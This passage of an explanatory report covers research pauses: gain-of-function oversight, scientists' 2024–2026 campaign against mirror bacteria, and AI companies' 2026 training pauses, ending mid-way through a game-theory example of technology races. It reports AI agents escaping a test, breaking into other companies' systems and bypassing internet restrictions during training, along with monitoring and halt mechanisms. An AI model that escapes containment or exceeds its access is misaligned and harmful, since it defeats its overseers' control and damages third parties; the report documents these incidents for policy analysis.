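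The best-known foreign case is the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which received NIH money through an American non-profit, EcoHealth Alliance. The grant began in 2014, before the pause, so the pause did not drive the work to China, but there is a dispute over whether it should have stopped the work there. In 2016 NIH staff asked EcoHealth about experiments with hybrid coronaviruses, and allowed them to continue on condition that they stop if a hybrid grew more than ten times as well as the original virus. Britschgi regards this as gain-of-function research that NIH kept funding despite the pause, while NIH maintained that it did not meet the definition. The hybrids that EcoHealth reported were too distantly related to the COVID-19 virus to have been its source, but the case shows how much a pause can depend on the judgement of the agency funding the work.

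Privately funded research is the larger gap in oversight. In 2022 researchers at Boston University made a hybrid of two strains of the COVID-19 virus. The hybrid killed 80 per cent of the mice it infected, while the original strain killed all the mice it infected. NIH officials said they should have heard about the experiment beforehand. The university replied that it had paid for the experiment itself and did not need their permission.

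Under the 2026 policy, an institution that takes federal money could still carry out an experiment like that, but would have to report it once a year if it met either definition. Laboratories that take no federal money are only "strongly encouraged" to set up similar checks. Banning the work outright would take an act of Congress.

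## Scientists' campaign against mirror life, 2024–2026

In December 2024, 38 scientists, including some who had hoped to create mirror life themselves, asked everyone not to try to make it. They did so before anyone knew how to make such an organism, whereas the flu researchers of 2012 paused their work only after they had made the virus that frightened people.

### Left-handed and right-handed molecules

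Many molecules in living things can exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a pair of hands. Both forms contain the same atoms joined in the same order, but neither can be turned to match the other, a property chemists call chirality. Life almost always uses left-handed amino acids in proteins and right-handed building blocks in DNA and RNA.

Handedness matters because the molecules in a cell work by fitting together. An enzyme that cuts up a natural protein can't fit the mirror version, much as a left hand doesn't fit a right-hand glove. But if all the molecules in a bacterium were reversed, they would still fit one another, and the bacterium should work as well as the natural one. Evolution moves in small steps and could not reverse everything at once, so a mirror bacterium could only come from a laboratory.

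A mirror bacterium would need food it could digest. Some nutrients have no handedness, and the gut bacterium *E. coli* can grow on those alone. In *Confronting risks of mirror life*, published in *Science*, Adamala, Agashe and 36 colleagues (2024) concluded that many natural environments, including the insides of animals, contain enough of these nutrients for common bacteria to grow. Biologists could also give a mirror bacterium the genes to digest natural glucose.

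Such a bacterium might be very hard to stop. Bacteria often enter the body through small breaks in the skin or gut, and a healthy immune system clears them. Part of that defence depends on cutting up an invader's proteins and displaying the pieces, which helps the body make antibodies. In experiments, mirror proteins have resisted this cutting and have not reliably triggered antibodies. A mirror bacterium might therefore multiply unchecked, and it might not need the adaptations natural bacteria use to infect a particular host. The 38 scientists feared it could infect an unusually wide range of animals and plants.

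Viruses and amoebae limit the growth of natural bacteria in the wild, but the viruses could not infect a mirror cell, and many of the predators might be unable to digest one. Most antibiotics would also fail, because they have to fit a target of the right handedness. Adamala and colleagues could not rule out that a mirror bacterium would spread across many ecosystems and cause lethal infections in "a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans".

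Biological containment, the idea promoted at Asilomar, would help less with mirror bacteria. Designers could make a mirror bacterium depend on nutrients found only in laboratories, but once it existed, somebody else could fairly easily engineer the dependence away. New drugs might protect some people, but nobody could treat every forest and field.

### How the researchers changed their minds

A 1992 letter in *Science* had already warned that mirror organisms "would have built-in immunity to attack from 'normal' life" and that anyone planning to make them should think carefully first (quoted in Smith, 2025, *Opening remarks*).

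The US National Science Foundation still awarded two grants in 2019, worth nearly $4 million in total, to "design, construct, and safely deploy synthetic mirror cells", according to the Congressional Research Service (2025). Public funders in China and Europe supported related work. The research was attractive partly for its medical potential. The body struggles to break down mirror proteins, so they could serve as long-lasting drugs, and mirror bacteria might produce them in bulk.

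Much of the pressure to examine the risks came from outside the field. According to Ornes, in *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*, someone in the biosecurity group at Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker, suggested investigating mirror life. In 2019 it began funding Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, to study biosecurity problems that included this one. The Scientist's *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth* describes enthusiasm fading as synthetic biologists discussed their plans with scientists in other fields. This is plausible, because chemists who can build mirror proteins don't necessarily know what amoebae eat. Ephraim Anderson had complained of a similar gap in knowledge among the molecular biologists at Asilomar.

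Ornes reports that by 2024, many researchers involved in a National Science Foundation meeting on mirror life five years earlier had reversed course. They included Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, who had worked towards a mirror cell. Michael Kay, a biochemist at the University of Utah, had also hoped to help create one, according to Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*. Most of the 38 said they had at first doubted that mirror bacteria could pose a major risk.

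### What the 2024 paper asked for

The paper's main recommendation was that nobody should create mirror organisms, even with built-in safeguards, unless compelling evidence emerged that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous. Until then, the 38 wanted a ban on research aimed at creating mirror bacteria, and wanted funders to say publicly that they would not pay for it.

They also wanted to block two of the components: a complete set of mirror genes and a set of mirror proteins large enough to build a cell. They suggested considering whether to monitor sales of the building blocks of mirror DNA.

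They proposed no new restrictions on making individual mirror molecules for research or medicine. They also wanted most work on building natural-handed cells from scratch to continue, although success could show others how to build a mirror cell. Under their proposals, scientists could study how to detect mirror bacteria and how immune systems respond to mirror molecules, as long as they worked openly and made neither the organism nor its key components.

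### Two years of meetings and statements

In February 2025, nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers at the Asilomar anniversary meeting signed an appeal against creating mirror life "unless future research convincingly demonstrates that it would not pose severe risks", according to Think Global Health. Conferences followed in Paris, Manchester and Washington. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium. The World Health Organization's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) found that mirror life had few foreseeable benefits beyond satisfying curiosity and technical ambition. *Mirror Life*, by the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, called for governments to agree on "red lines" well before anyone could build a mirror organism.

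Most published estimates put mirror life 10 to 30 years away, and *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein et al., 2026) still gave that range in November. Chemists have made long stretches of mirror DNA and enzymes that copy it, but nobody has built even a natural bacterium entirely from non-living parts. Adamala thinks the remaining work is hard but foreseeable. "I can draw you a list of things that need to happen," she said in Scientific American's *Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*.

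This agreement is less independent than it looks. Many later estimates come from the technical report that accompanied the 2024 paper. Several of the 38 helped to found the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, a non-profit that promotes discussion of the risks. The fund requested the Washington workshop, which the US National Academies ran. It also provides the secretariat for the Carnegie Endowment's Mirror Life Policy Working Group, which is drawing up recommendations for governments. That group does have some international standing, since its four leaders include the president of the European Research Council and Chenli Liu, who heads a Chinese Academy of Sciences institute and was one of the 38.

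Very little of this is binding. In February 2026, *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) found no sign of a moratorium on research aimed directly at mirror life. Several American funders had said they would not support such research, while Britain's main public funder had only added mirror biology to a list of topics that could be misused. The firmest limit so far is the American policy of July 2026, which bars federal money for creating mirror organisms. The Biological Weapons Convention would cover a mirror bacterium made as a weapon, but a company using one to make drugs could claim a peaceful purpose.

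### The dispute over mirror ribosomes

Few people object to making mirror molecules, and hardly anyone now defends making mirror organisms. People disagree about the steps in between, especially building a mirror version of the ribosome, the structure that assembles proteins in every cell. Chemists have to make mirror proteins by laborious synthesis. A mirror ribosome could make the work far easier, both for drug companies and for anyone trying to assemble a mirror cell.

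According to *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), the National Academies' record of the Washington workshop, the molecular biologist Andrew Ellington said a mirror ribosome might be a red line. Biologists already make proteins in a test tube with a mixture of purified cell parts called a PURE system. If a mirror version could copy itself, putting it inside a membrane might produce something close to a living cell. Joel Schneider, another participant, thought big technical hurdles might remain even then. Romy Chakraborty said it was too early to choose measures for reducing the risk.

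Paul-Enguerrand Fady, of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, told Ireland that he would rather nobody made mirror ribosomes. He could accept their use outside cells if nobody ever put them in one, but everyone who later learned the method would have to observe that limit. Adamala and colleagues rejected built-in safeguards for mirror bacteria for much the same reason.

Their own paper doesn't settle the question, because a ribosome is only part of the full set of proteins they wanted to block, and they did not name it. Two of the 38, Neal Devaraj and Farren Isaacs, later joined three other scholars in proposing "stop and think" lines, at which researchers would pause to decide whether to continue. A reply in Issues in Science and Technology, *A Firebreak for Mirror Life*, objected that this suits legitimate researchers but neglects people who want to cause a catastrophe.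 Such people would ignore the lines, but they would probably start from whatever legitimate researchers had published, so it still matters a good deal where the legitimate work stops.

### Is the danger overstated?

According to Scientific American, Ellington expected mirror bacteria to compete badly with natural ones and questioned the need to raise the alarm so early. The 38 scientists had already conceded that mirror bacteria would be worse at using many natural nutrients, but they thought that freedom from predators might make up for this, which nobody has tested.

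The immune system might also cope better than they feared. It recognises invaders partly by the sugars on their surfaces, and the handedness of those sugars varies between species. Computer simulations by Fady's organisation suggest that few existing antibiotics would work on mirror bacteria, but he is less certain that the bacteria would evade the immune system and wants laboratories to test this. They could do so with mirror molecules that cannot reproduce.

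Some of the unease is about who funds the campaign. GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026), an account of a debate in Geneva, points out that mainstream public agencies paid for the early research, while much of the money for the warnings has come from philanthropies and networks concerned with human extinction. Those funders may well have influenced which risks got attention. But the 38 included people whose own grants gave them a reason to reach the opposite conclusion.

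Alta Charo, a lawyer and bioethicist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, raised a more practical objection at the Washington workshop. She argued that a moratorium without criteria for ending it is a prohibition, and recalled that badly worded bans on human cloning had also covered ordinary laboratory work. "Compelling evidence" is a vague criterion. Experiments with mirror molecules could show that immune systems recognise them after all, but not how a population of mirror bacteria would behave in soil or seawater, so the ban might never end. That would be a serious loss if medicine needed mirror bacteria, but WHO thinks chemical synthesis could supply enough mirror molecules without them.

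### How much the scientists gave up

Nobody could have made a mirror bacterium in 2024. The scientists gave up trying to make one, although public agencies had recently been willing to fund the attempt. That counts as restraint, but it required little sacrifice. The goal was at least a decade away, few careers depended on it, and no company had a product to lose. Adamala and Kay could continue working on synthetic cells and mirror proteins. By contrast, the biologists who joined the 1974 moratorium postponed experiments that they or their competitors could have done within months.

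The danger was shared, so it also gave nobody a reason to race. Creating a mirror bacterium first would not protect anyone from one made by somebody else.

According to Noema's *The Doomsday Organism*, the 2024 technical report argued that well-intentioned research would probably lead to mirror life eventually if nobody raised serious concerns. *Prevention Beats Nonproliferation* (Cuéllar, Hinderstein and Relman, 2025) contends that preventing the capability is better than trying to contain it afterwards. One difficulty with acting early, which Szilard met in 1935, is that others may think it premature. Sana Zakaria of RAND Europe said that many of the people she consults feel it is too soon for rules, and asked what signs would show them that it no longer was.

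### What would put the agreement under strain

In 2025 two of the 38 wrote in Think Global Health that they knew of no scientist who still aimed to create mirror life. Nobody inspects laboratories to verify this. A newsletter, SNS's *HOW CLOSE IS MIRROR LIFE REALLY?* (2026), claimed that the leading Chinese scientist in the field did not want to stop. This is weak evidence of a rival programme, because the 2024 paper allows most work on mirror molecules to continue. But even a mistaken suspicion could do damage, as American and Soviet suspicions about biological weapons did. RAND's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* therefore recommends openness and early talks with China, and warns that an agreement among allies alone could provoke the competition it was meant to prevent.

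The agreement would also be harder to maintain if making a mirror cell became cheaper. At present, it would take so much money and skill that only a few groups could attempt it, and many of the people with the skill have signed a statement on the issue. Each advance in mirror chemistry or synthetic cells could increase the number of groups able to try. Noema quotes the Harvard geneticist George Church, one of the 38, as saying that somebody "sufficiently mischievous" could already start from published work.

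John Glass, a synthetic biologist at the J. Craig Venter Institute and another of the 38, worries that a drug company might promise to build a perfectly safe mirror organism and keep it contained. If mirror bacteria were by far the cheapest way to make a valuable drug, somebody would finally have a strong reason to build them. A private company that took no federal money could do so without breaking the July 2026 policy.

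## AI developers, 2014–2026: companies founded out of fear, then short pauses

Unlike the scientists who gave up trying to make mirror life once they came to fear it, several people who feared advanced AI founded companies to build it. They did so because they expected somebody to build it anyway and trusted themselves more than the people who were ahead.

### Fear of Google and the start of OpenAI

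Shane Legg, a founder of the London company DeepMind, told an interviewer in 2011 that AI was his "number 1 risk for this century". After Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, some people who shared Legg's fear also worried that one large company would control the technology. They included Elon Musk, an early investor in DeepMind, and Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator. In February 2015 Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity".

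Three months later Altman sent Musk an email, which became public as a court exhibit after Musk sued OpenAI. Altman wrote that humanity could "almost definitely not" be stopped from developing AI. In that case, he wrote, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first", and he suggested "a Manhattan Project for AI". Musk thought this was probably worth a conversation. In December they and several others announced OpenAI, a non-profit laboratory.

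Conant had reasoned much the same way about the atomic bomb in 1941. But his rival was Nazi Germany, while Altman's was an American company whose AI researchers included people who shared his fears. Altman doesn't mention in the email asking them to slow down.

Other exhibits show that fear of a rival pushed up spending. In February 2016, when OpenAI was deciding what to pay its researchers, Musk urged his colleagues to offer more and wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress". By September 2017 the founders had begun to fear one another. Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman told Musk they shared his worry that Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, could create an "AGI dictatorship". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most of what people can.) They added that the control Musk wanted over OpenAI could let him become a dictator too. Musk left the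 board in 2018.

These messages are better evidence than public statements, since the writers did not expect the public to read them. Still, Altman was asking a rich man known for fearing AI to support a new laboratory. Like Ovchinnikov with the Soviet leadership, he had a motive to choose the argument most likely to persuade. Altman's blog post suggests that he also believed it.

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI before it did, and to start helping that project instead. OpenAI would decide for itself when a project had come that close. In 2026 it was still competing with several close rivals that professed the same concern for safety.

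### Why Amodei and his colleagues founded Anthropic

Dario Amodei left OpenAI with several colleagues and founded Anthropic in 2021. In a November 2026 essay, he writes that he joined the field in 2014 because he hoped AI would speed up medical research. By 2016 he was studying its risks and wondering whether to work on AI at all. He decided that how dangerous AI would be depended on the choices of the people building it, and that a careful company could make everyone safer, including the users of other companies' models.

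Amodei calls the method a "race to the top". Anthropic adopts a safety practice, people join because of it, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says that after a few such messages, other companies almost always take more interest in the practice. He denies that this means rushing to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI. But he admits that the method works best for the leading company, and that leading speeds up the whole field.

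Mowshowitz (2026), a blogger who follows the industry closely, objects in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic draws its rivals into two races, one towards better safety practices and one towards superintelligence. He thinks even Anthropic's own practices are far from good enough, so he doesn't think the safety gains make up for the race to superintelligence.

Anthropic finished training its first chatbot, Claude, in the summer of 2022 but did not release it, partly for fear of setting off a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and the race began anyway. Anthropic had sacrificed the chance to be first, but this delayed the race by a few months at most.

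More companies followed. Musk started xAI in 2023, and Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 to start Safe Superintelligence. Most of these people would probably have worked on AI elsewhere if they had been less afraid, so their fear may not have added much to the total effort. But it did add competitors, and each new one gave the others another reason to hurry.

### The six-month pause that nobody took, 2023

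In March 2023, shortly after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit led by Max Tegmark, published an open letter. It asked all AI laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause was meant to cover every important developer and be verifiable by outsiders. If the companies did not agree to it quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium. More than 30,000 people signed, including Musk.

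None of the leading companies paused. In April Altman said that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not start for some time, but he did not present this as a response to the letter. OpenAI kept building on GPT-4. Google merged its two AI laboratories the same month and announced in May that it was training a new flagship model, Gemini. Anthropic raised $450 million in May and released Claude 2 in July. According to TechCrunch, Anthropic had told investors that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up". Musk had incorporated xAI the same month the letter came out, and he announced the company in July.

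In May 2023, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority". In July, seven companies made voluntary promises to the White House on matters such as outside testing, but none promised to slow down.

Amodei wrote in September 2026 that a pause had "made little sense" in 2023 because nobody would have known what to do with the time. The models of the day could not act coherently on their own or deceive anyone very well, so studying them would have revealed little about more dangerous ones. That is a fair point about research, but the letter had also suggested using the six months to agree on shared safety rules, and the companies could have done that with GPT-4. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026), Lehane, OpenAI's head of global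 affairs, was still calling for shared standards on when development should slow or stop.

### Calls for a slowdown, June and July 2026

On 4 June 2026, Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. The company disclosed that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of its code, and warned that AI might soon be able to build its own successors without meaningful human oversight. As Fudan University describes the proposal, well-funded laboratories in several countries would stop together, under the same conditions and with effective verification. A laboratory that stopped alone would fall behind and achieve much less, and Anthropic did not stop any of its own work.

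The US government stopped sales of some AI models, but not training. Parekh (2026) recalls in *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* that in June the government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days and then restricted OpenAI's.

In July, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published the open letter "Pacing the Frontier". Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, counted 1,224 signatures from frontier companies. The employees wanted the US government to help develop tools for slowing AI down later, without requiring anyone to slow down yet.

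The signatories said that no company could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure". Some had the atomic bomb in mind. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared the coming speed-up in AI to a runaway chain reaction. His colleague Alex Zhao warned that, as in the Manhattan Project, governments afraid of falling behind might accept catastrophic risks. Altman said OpenAI had helped with the wording, so its employees were not defying management by signing.

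### OpenAI's halts in July and August

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test and broken into other companies' systems. Altman said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". OpenAI immediately stopped its researchers from running frontier models where the models could execute code or reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then checked each kind of work before letting it resume.

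A second alarm followed on 7 August, when OpenAI told Axios it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had "critical" hacking abilities (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). OpenAI's own safety rules, the Preparedness Framework, required it to slow development until it had adequate safeguards. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security standards.

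OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) followed on 18 August. OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. In this later stage of training, a model practises tasks and receives rewards for doing them well. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, as was much of the work on Astra. Smaller training runs and safety tests continued, and safety research was due to resume first. The company described "great cost and delays to frontier research". Monitoring alone now added roughly 20 per cent to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

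Altman posted online that the whole field would have to coordinate but OpenAI would "act unilaterally in the meantime", and he told ABC News nothing further in *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026). Outsiders had few ways to check that OpenAI did act. In its August statement, OpenAI said it intended to involve external organisations but named none that had confirmed the pause.

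Anthropic also found failures that summer. It moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability work, froze some of its training set-ups and paused non-essential training, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) in the Chinese newspaper 北京商报.

These halts were more like the American government's response to the laboratory accidents of 2014 than like the Berg letter, because the companies stopped after something had gone wrong, although researchers had imagined such dangers for years. OpenAI, however, already had a written rule requiring it to slow down when a model might be too dangerous. By 11 September it had launched Astra, five weeks after announcing the slowdown.

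### Amodei's September essay and his rivals' replies

That week Altman told his staff that he might try to arrange a voluntary pause with rival companies. Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on Saturday 12 September. He argued for slowing down because AI had been speeding up AI development since about the summer, and because the July incident at OpenAI might have been catastrophic if the agents had been more capable. He feared that such agents could do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage within six to twelve months.

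Amodei proposed three steps. First, each company would let outside evaluators work inside it with much the same access as employees. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Governments would help, because some agreements between competitors could be illegal. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Amodei said that "pacing" did not mean halting training, and training continued.

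By that night the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had publicly agreed with Amodei, Parekh reports. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most of the chips used to train AI, had publicly opposed a slowdown two days earlier. The quick agreement is encouraging compared with Joliot's reply to the secrecy plan of 1939. But it required no sacrifice from the other companies, because Amodei had not asked any of them to stop training or to give up a particular lead.

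### OpenAI's second pause and the White House accord

On 20 September an OpenAI agent gained limited access to the public internet during training. OpenAI stopped that run, according to the company's account quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models after agent bypasses internet restrictions* (2026). It then suspended all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools, until it had fixed the gap and tested the system further. ChatGPT and the service for outside programmers kept running.

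OpenAI dates the pause from 20 September to 1 October. However, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the company decided to halt development on 25 September, hours after disclosing other incidents. If so, the full pause lasted about six days. OpenAI set the conditions for resuming and judged whether it had met them. It said it expected to have to "hit pause" again.

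In November OpenAI described permanent changes. Frontier training now runs without internet access, and a central system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (2026) reports in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表*. These measures may matter more than the pause because they remain in place after it.

President Trump and Xi Jinping agreed at a meeting to share information on AI dangers, but Trump told reporters afterward that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". On 29 September, while OpenAI's training was still paused, he gathered industry leaders at the White House. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump called "morally binding".

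Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The companies accepted "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by independent board members. They did not agree to stop or delay anything. Amodei called the accord "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility. OpenAI had paused, but customers would hardly have noticed, because it announced a range of new products at its developer conference the same day.

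### Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks

Anthropic's main act of restraint came on 30 November, when Amodei announced that it had delayed the start of pretraining for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training, in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text and other data.

No incident prompted the delay, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Anthropic wanted time to protect its models from theft and improve its alignment work, and Amodei said he would postpone the start of training again if necessary. Research on making models more capable continued, as did sales, although the company had also paused the launch of new frontier models.

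As a further experiment, Anthropic promised to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on improving later models. Amodei wants a law that would initially set this wait at 60 to 90 days.

Outsiders had a better chance of verifying this delay than of verifying OpenAI's pauses, because Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators who could in principle see whether a large training run had started. But Anthropic chose the evaluators and the length of the delay, and no law required it to use evaluators or to delay.

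### How much time the delays bought

Amodei called a six-week postponement of pretraining "very substantial". In the AI Futures Project's reply, Lifland reports that, in the group's model, this would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though the group thinks that estimate is slightly too low. On those figures, Anthropic would have to postpone pretraining by two to three weeks to delay dangerous capabilities by one day.

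Amodei and Lifland's group are measuring different things. Amodei compares the delay with the distance between companies. If Anthropic is three months ahead of a rival, six weeks is about half of its lead. Lifland's group looks at when dangerous AI will arrive. Anthropic's researchers keep working during those six weeks, so they can begin in January with better methods than they would have had in November, which makes up for much of the lost time. Both figures can therefore be right. That is discouraging for anyone hoping that companies will slow down voluntarily, because Anthropic gives up much of its lead for a delay that hardly benefits anyone else.

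The delay can still be useful, because its main purpose was not to slow the whole field. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to prevent the theft of a dangerous model, the number of days by which AI progress slips is a poor measure of the benefit.

The 14-day wait should do more, because it applies to research and repeats with each new model. If Anthropic keeps it up as AI takes over more of the research, Lifland's group expects it to delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay full research automation by about two months and white-collar automation by three and a half to five months.

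Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126 days. Researchers would keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse, and this limits the delay. Amodei had hoped that pacing might gain "an extra year or two", but nothing he has proposed in detail comes close to that. All these estimates depend on one model of how AI research speeds itself up, so they don't confirm one another.

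Nobody seems to have made a similar estimate for OpenAI's pauses. The September pause may have had more effect per day than Anthropic's delay, because it also stopped OpenAI's best models from using the tools they need to help with research.

Häggström (2026) is sharply critical of all this in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. He had earlier compared the industry to a driver doing 90 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and said Amodei's proposal was like slowing down to 50. After reading about the 14 days, he changed the 50 to 85.

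### Should one company stop alone?

By the autumn, some people were urging frontier companies to stop regardless of what their rivals did, and worried employees to resign. Scott Alexander named this position SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness", and argued against it. Joseph Rotblat had stopped unilaterally in 1944 by leaving Los Alamos, but he agreed not to tell his colleagues why.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, sets out Alexander's argument before attacking it. Alexander would prefer a worldwide pause, which he calls Plan A, but thinks it probably won't happen. He therefore thinks much of humanity's chance of surviving depends on Plan C, in which the more careful companies stay ahead and use their lead to make AI safe. He argues that if those companies stop and their safety-minded staff resign, the less careful ones will take over.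 He had made a similar distinction earlier in Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a mock dialogue in which one speaker proposes a pause together with China and the other keeps objecting to a pause without it.

In *Three Points About AI Safety*, the economist Decker (2026) agrees with Alexander. He argues that companies need a lead to take burdensome precautions, and that if the leaders paused, the companies behind would catch up and everyone would take more risks. Mechanize, an AI company, sponsored his post, though he says his views are independent.

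Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, thinks Alexander argued against a weak version of the unilateral pause. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) defends a pause that ends if others do not join it. A company would stop its frontier training, and perhaps its capabilities research, but keep its staff and move them to alignment and products. It could define the pause to suit its own teams, which is far easier than negotiating a definition with competitors. If no one followed, it would resume training, having lost some of its lead.

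This is a good answer to Alexander's main objection, because the careful company would still be competing. Alexander might reply that the companies should first agree that each will pause if the others do. Irving doubts this would be any easier. A company would have to act on ambiguous evidence about what its competitors were likely to do, which companies seldom do. His own plan has some of the same difficulty, since the company would have to decide when its rivals had failed to follow.

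Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects to Alexander's fallback plan itself. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (Vitalik, 2026), he compares it with the openly nationalist case for winning the race. The tone is very different, but in his view, under both, people who trust their own intentions should hurry to get a dangerous technology before anyone worse does. OpenAI's founders reasoned this way about Google in 2015. In a later reply, quoted in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026), Alexander stressed that his second choice, after a pause that included governments, was for the most safety-minded companies to arrange a pause among themselves.

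The pauses of 2026 leave the argument unsettled. OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped important work alone for a few weeks and remained leading competitors, which counts against the claim that no company can do so without falling behind. But each stopped to fix its own problems and planned to resume when it was ready, whatever its rivals did. Neither invited the others to join and waited to see whether they would, so Irving's version remains untested.

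### Do the warnings serve the companies?

Many people suspect that the companies warn about AI because it is good for business. According to The AI Daily Brief, an industry newsletter, critics of the July letter said the signatories wanted rules that would keep out competitors, were showing off their virtue, and were asking Washington to stop work that their employers could stop themselves.

The timing of these pauses and proposals sometimes looks convenient for the companies. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, notes that when Altman raised the idea of a joint pause, OpenAI was so short of computing capacity that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading on the day it announced its six-week delay, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a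 Speed Limit on AI Building AI*. One morning's share price is weak evidence, but it suggests that investors did not expect the delay to ruin the company.

An agreed slowdown could also benefit the leading company, because competitors would find it harder to catch up. Amodei argued that coordination would give companies time for safety "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He meant this to reassure them, but it might not reassure companies that are behind.

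The evidence doesn't fit well with the simplest version of the suspicion that these fears were commercially motivated. Altman and Amodei were worried before they had AI products to sell. The rules that Lehane proposed on OpenAI's behalf would apply to the few richest laboratories and exempt start-ups, so they don't seem designed to keep start-ups out. OpenAI also lost research time to the halts. Altman said the company would delay its stock market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions", though it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the time.

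The complaint that the companies could stop the work themselves is harder to answer. They say competition prevents it, and it probably would prevent a pause of a year or more, but they did stop for a few weeks when they were worried enough. Their fear seems real, but so far they have acted on it only when they could do so and remain competitive.

### Withholding the cryptography results

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government first, did not name the algorithms, and are keeping their methods secret. They said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer American standards designed to resist quantum computers. Both companies now plan to switch to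 those standards in the first half of 2027, earlier than they had intended.

Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, but independent cryptographers cannot check it, and they might have noticed something the companies missed. The reason for withholding it despite that drawback, as with the fission papers of 1940, is to keep a dangerous result from people who would use it.

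This secret may not last as long. Two companies found the weaknesses separately, so a third could find them too and might not tell anyone. Keeping them secret gives banks, governments and everyone else time to replace the vulnerable systems, but nobody knows how much time they have.

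## What models of technology races say about a danger shared by all

The leaders of AI companies say that competition rules out a long pause unless their rivals join in. Economists and philosophers have examined this kind of reasoning with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. In some of their models, a large enough shared danger stops the race, while in others the race continues even when the danger is the end of the world. Much of the disagreement comes from one assumption, which is easiest to see in a small example.

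### An example with two developers

Two developers can each race to build a powerful technology or wait. Winning is worth 10, an even split 5 and losing 0. A catastrophe is worth −100 to each of them, whoever causes it. If both wait, there is no risk and they split the prize. If only one races, there is a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe, and otherwise the racer wins. If both race, the chance of catastrophe is 12 per cent, and otherwise they split the prize.

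Suppose the rival waits. A developer who also waits gets 5. One who races gets, on average:

0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1

Waiting is therefore better. If the rival races, a developer who waits wins nothing and still faces a 10 per cent chance of losing 100, which averages −10. One who races gets:

0.88 × 5 − 0.12 × 100 = −7.6

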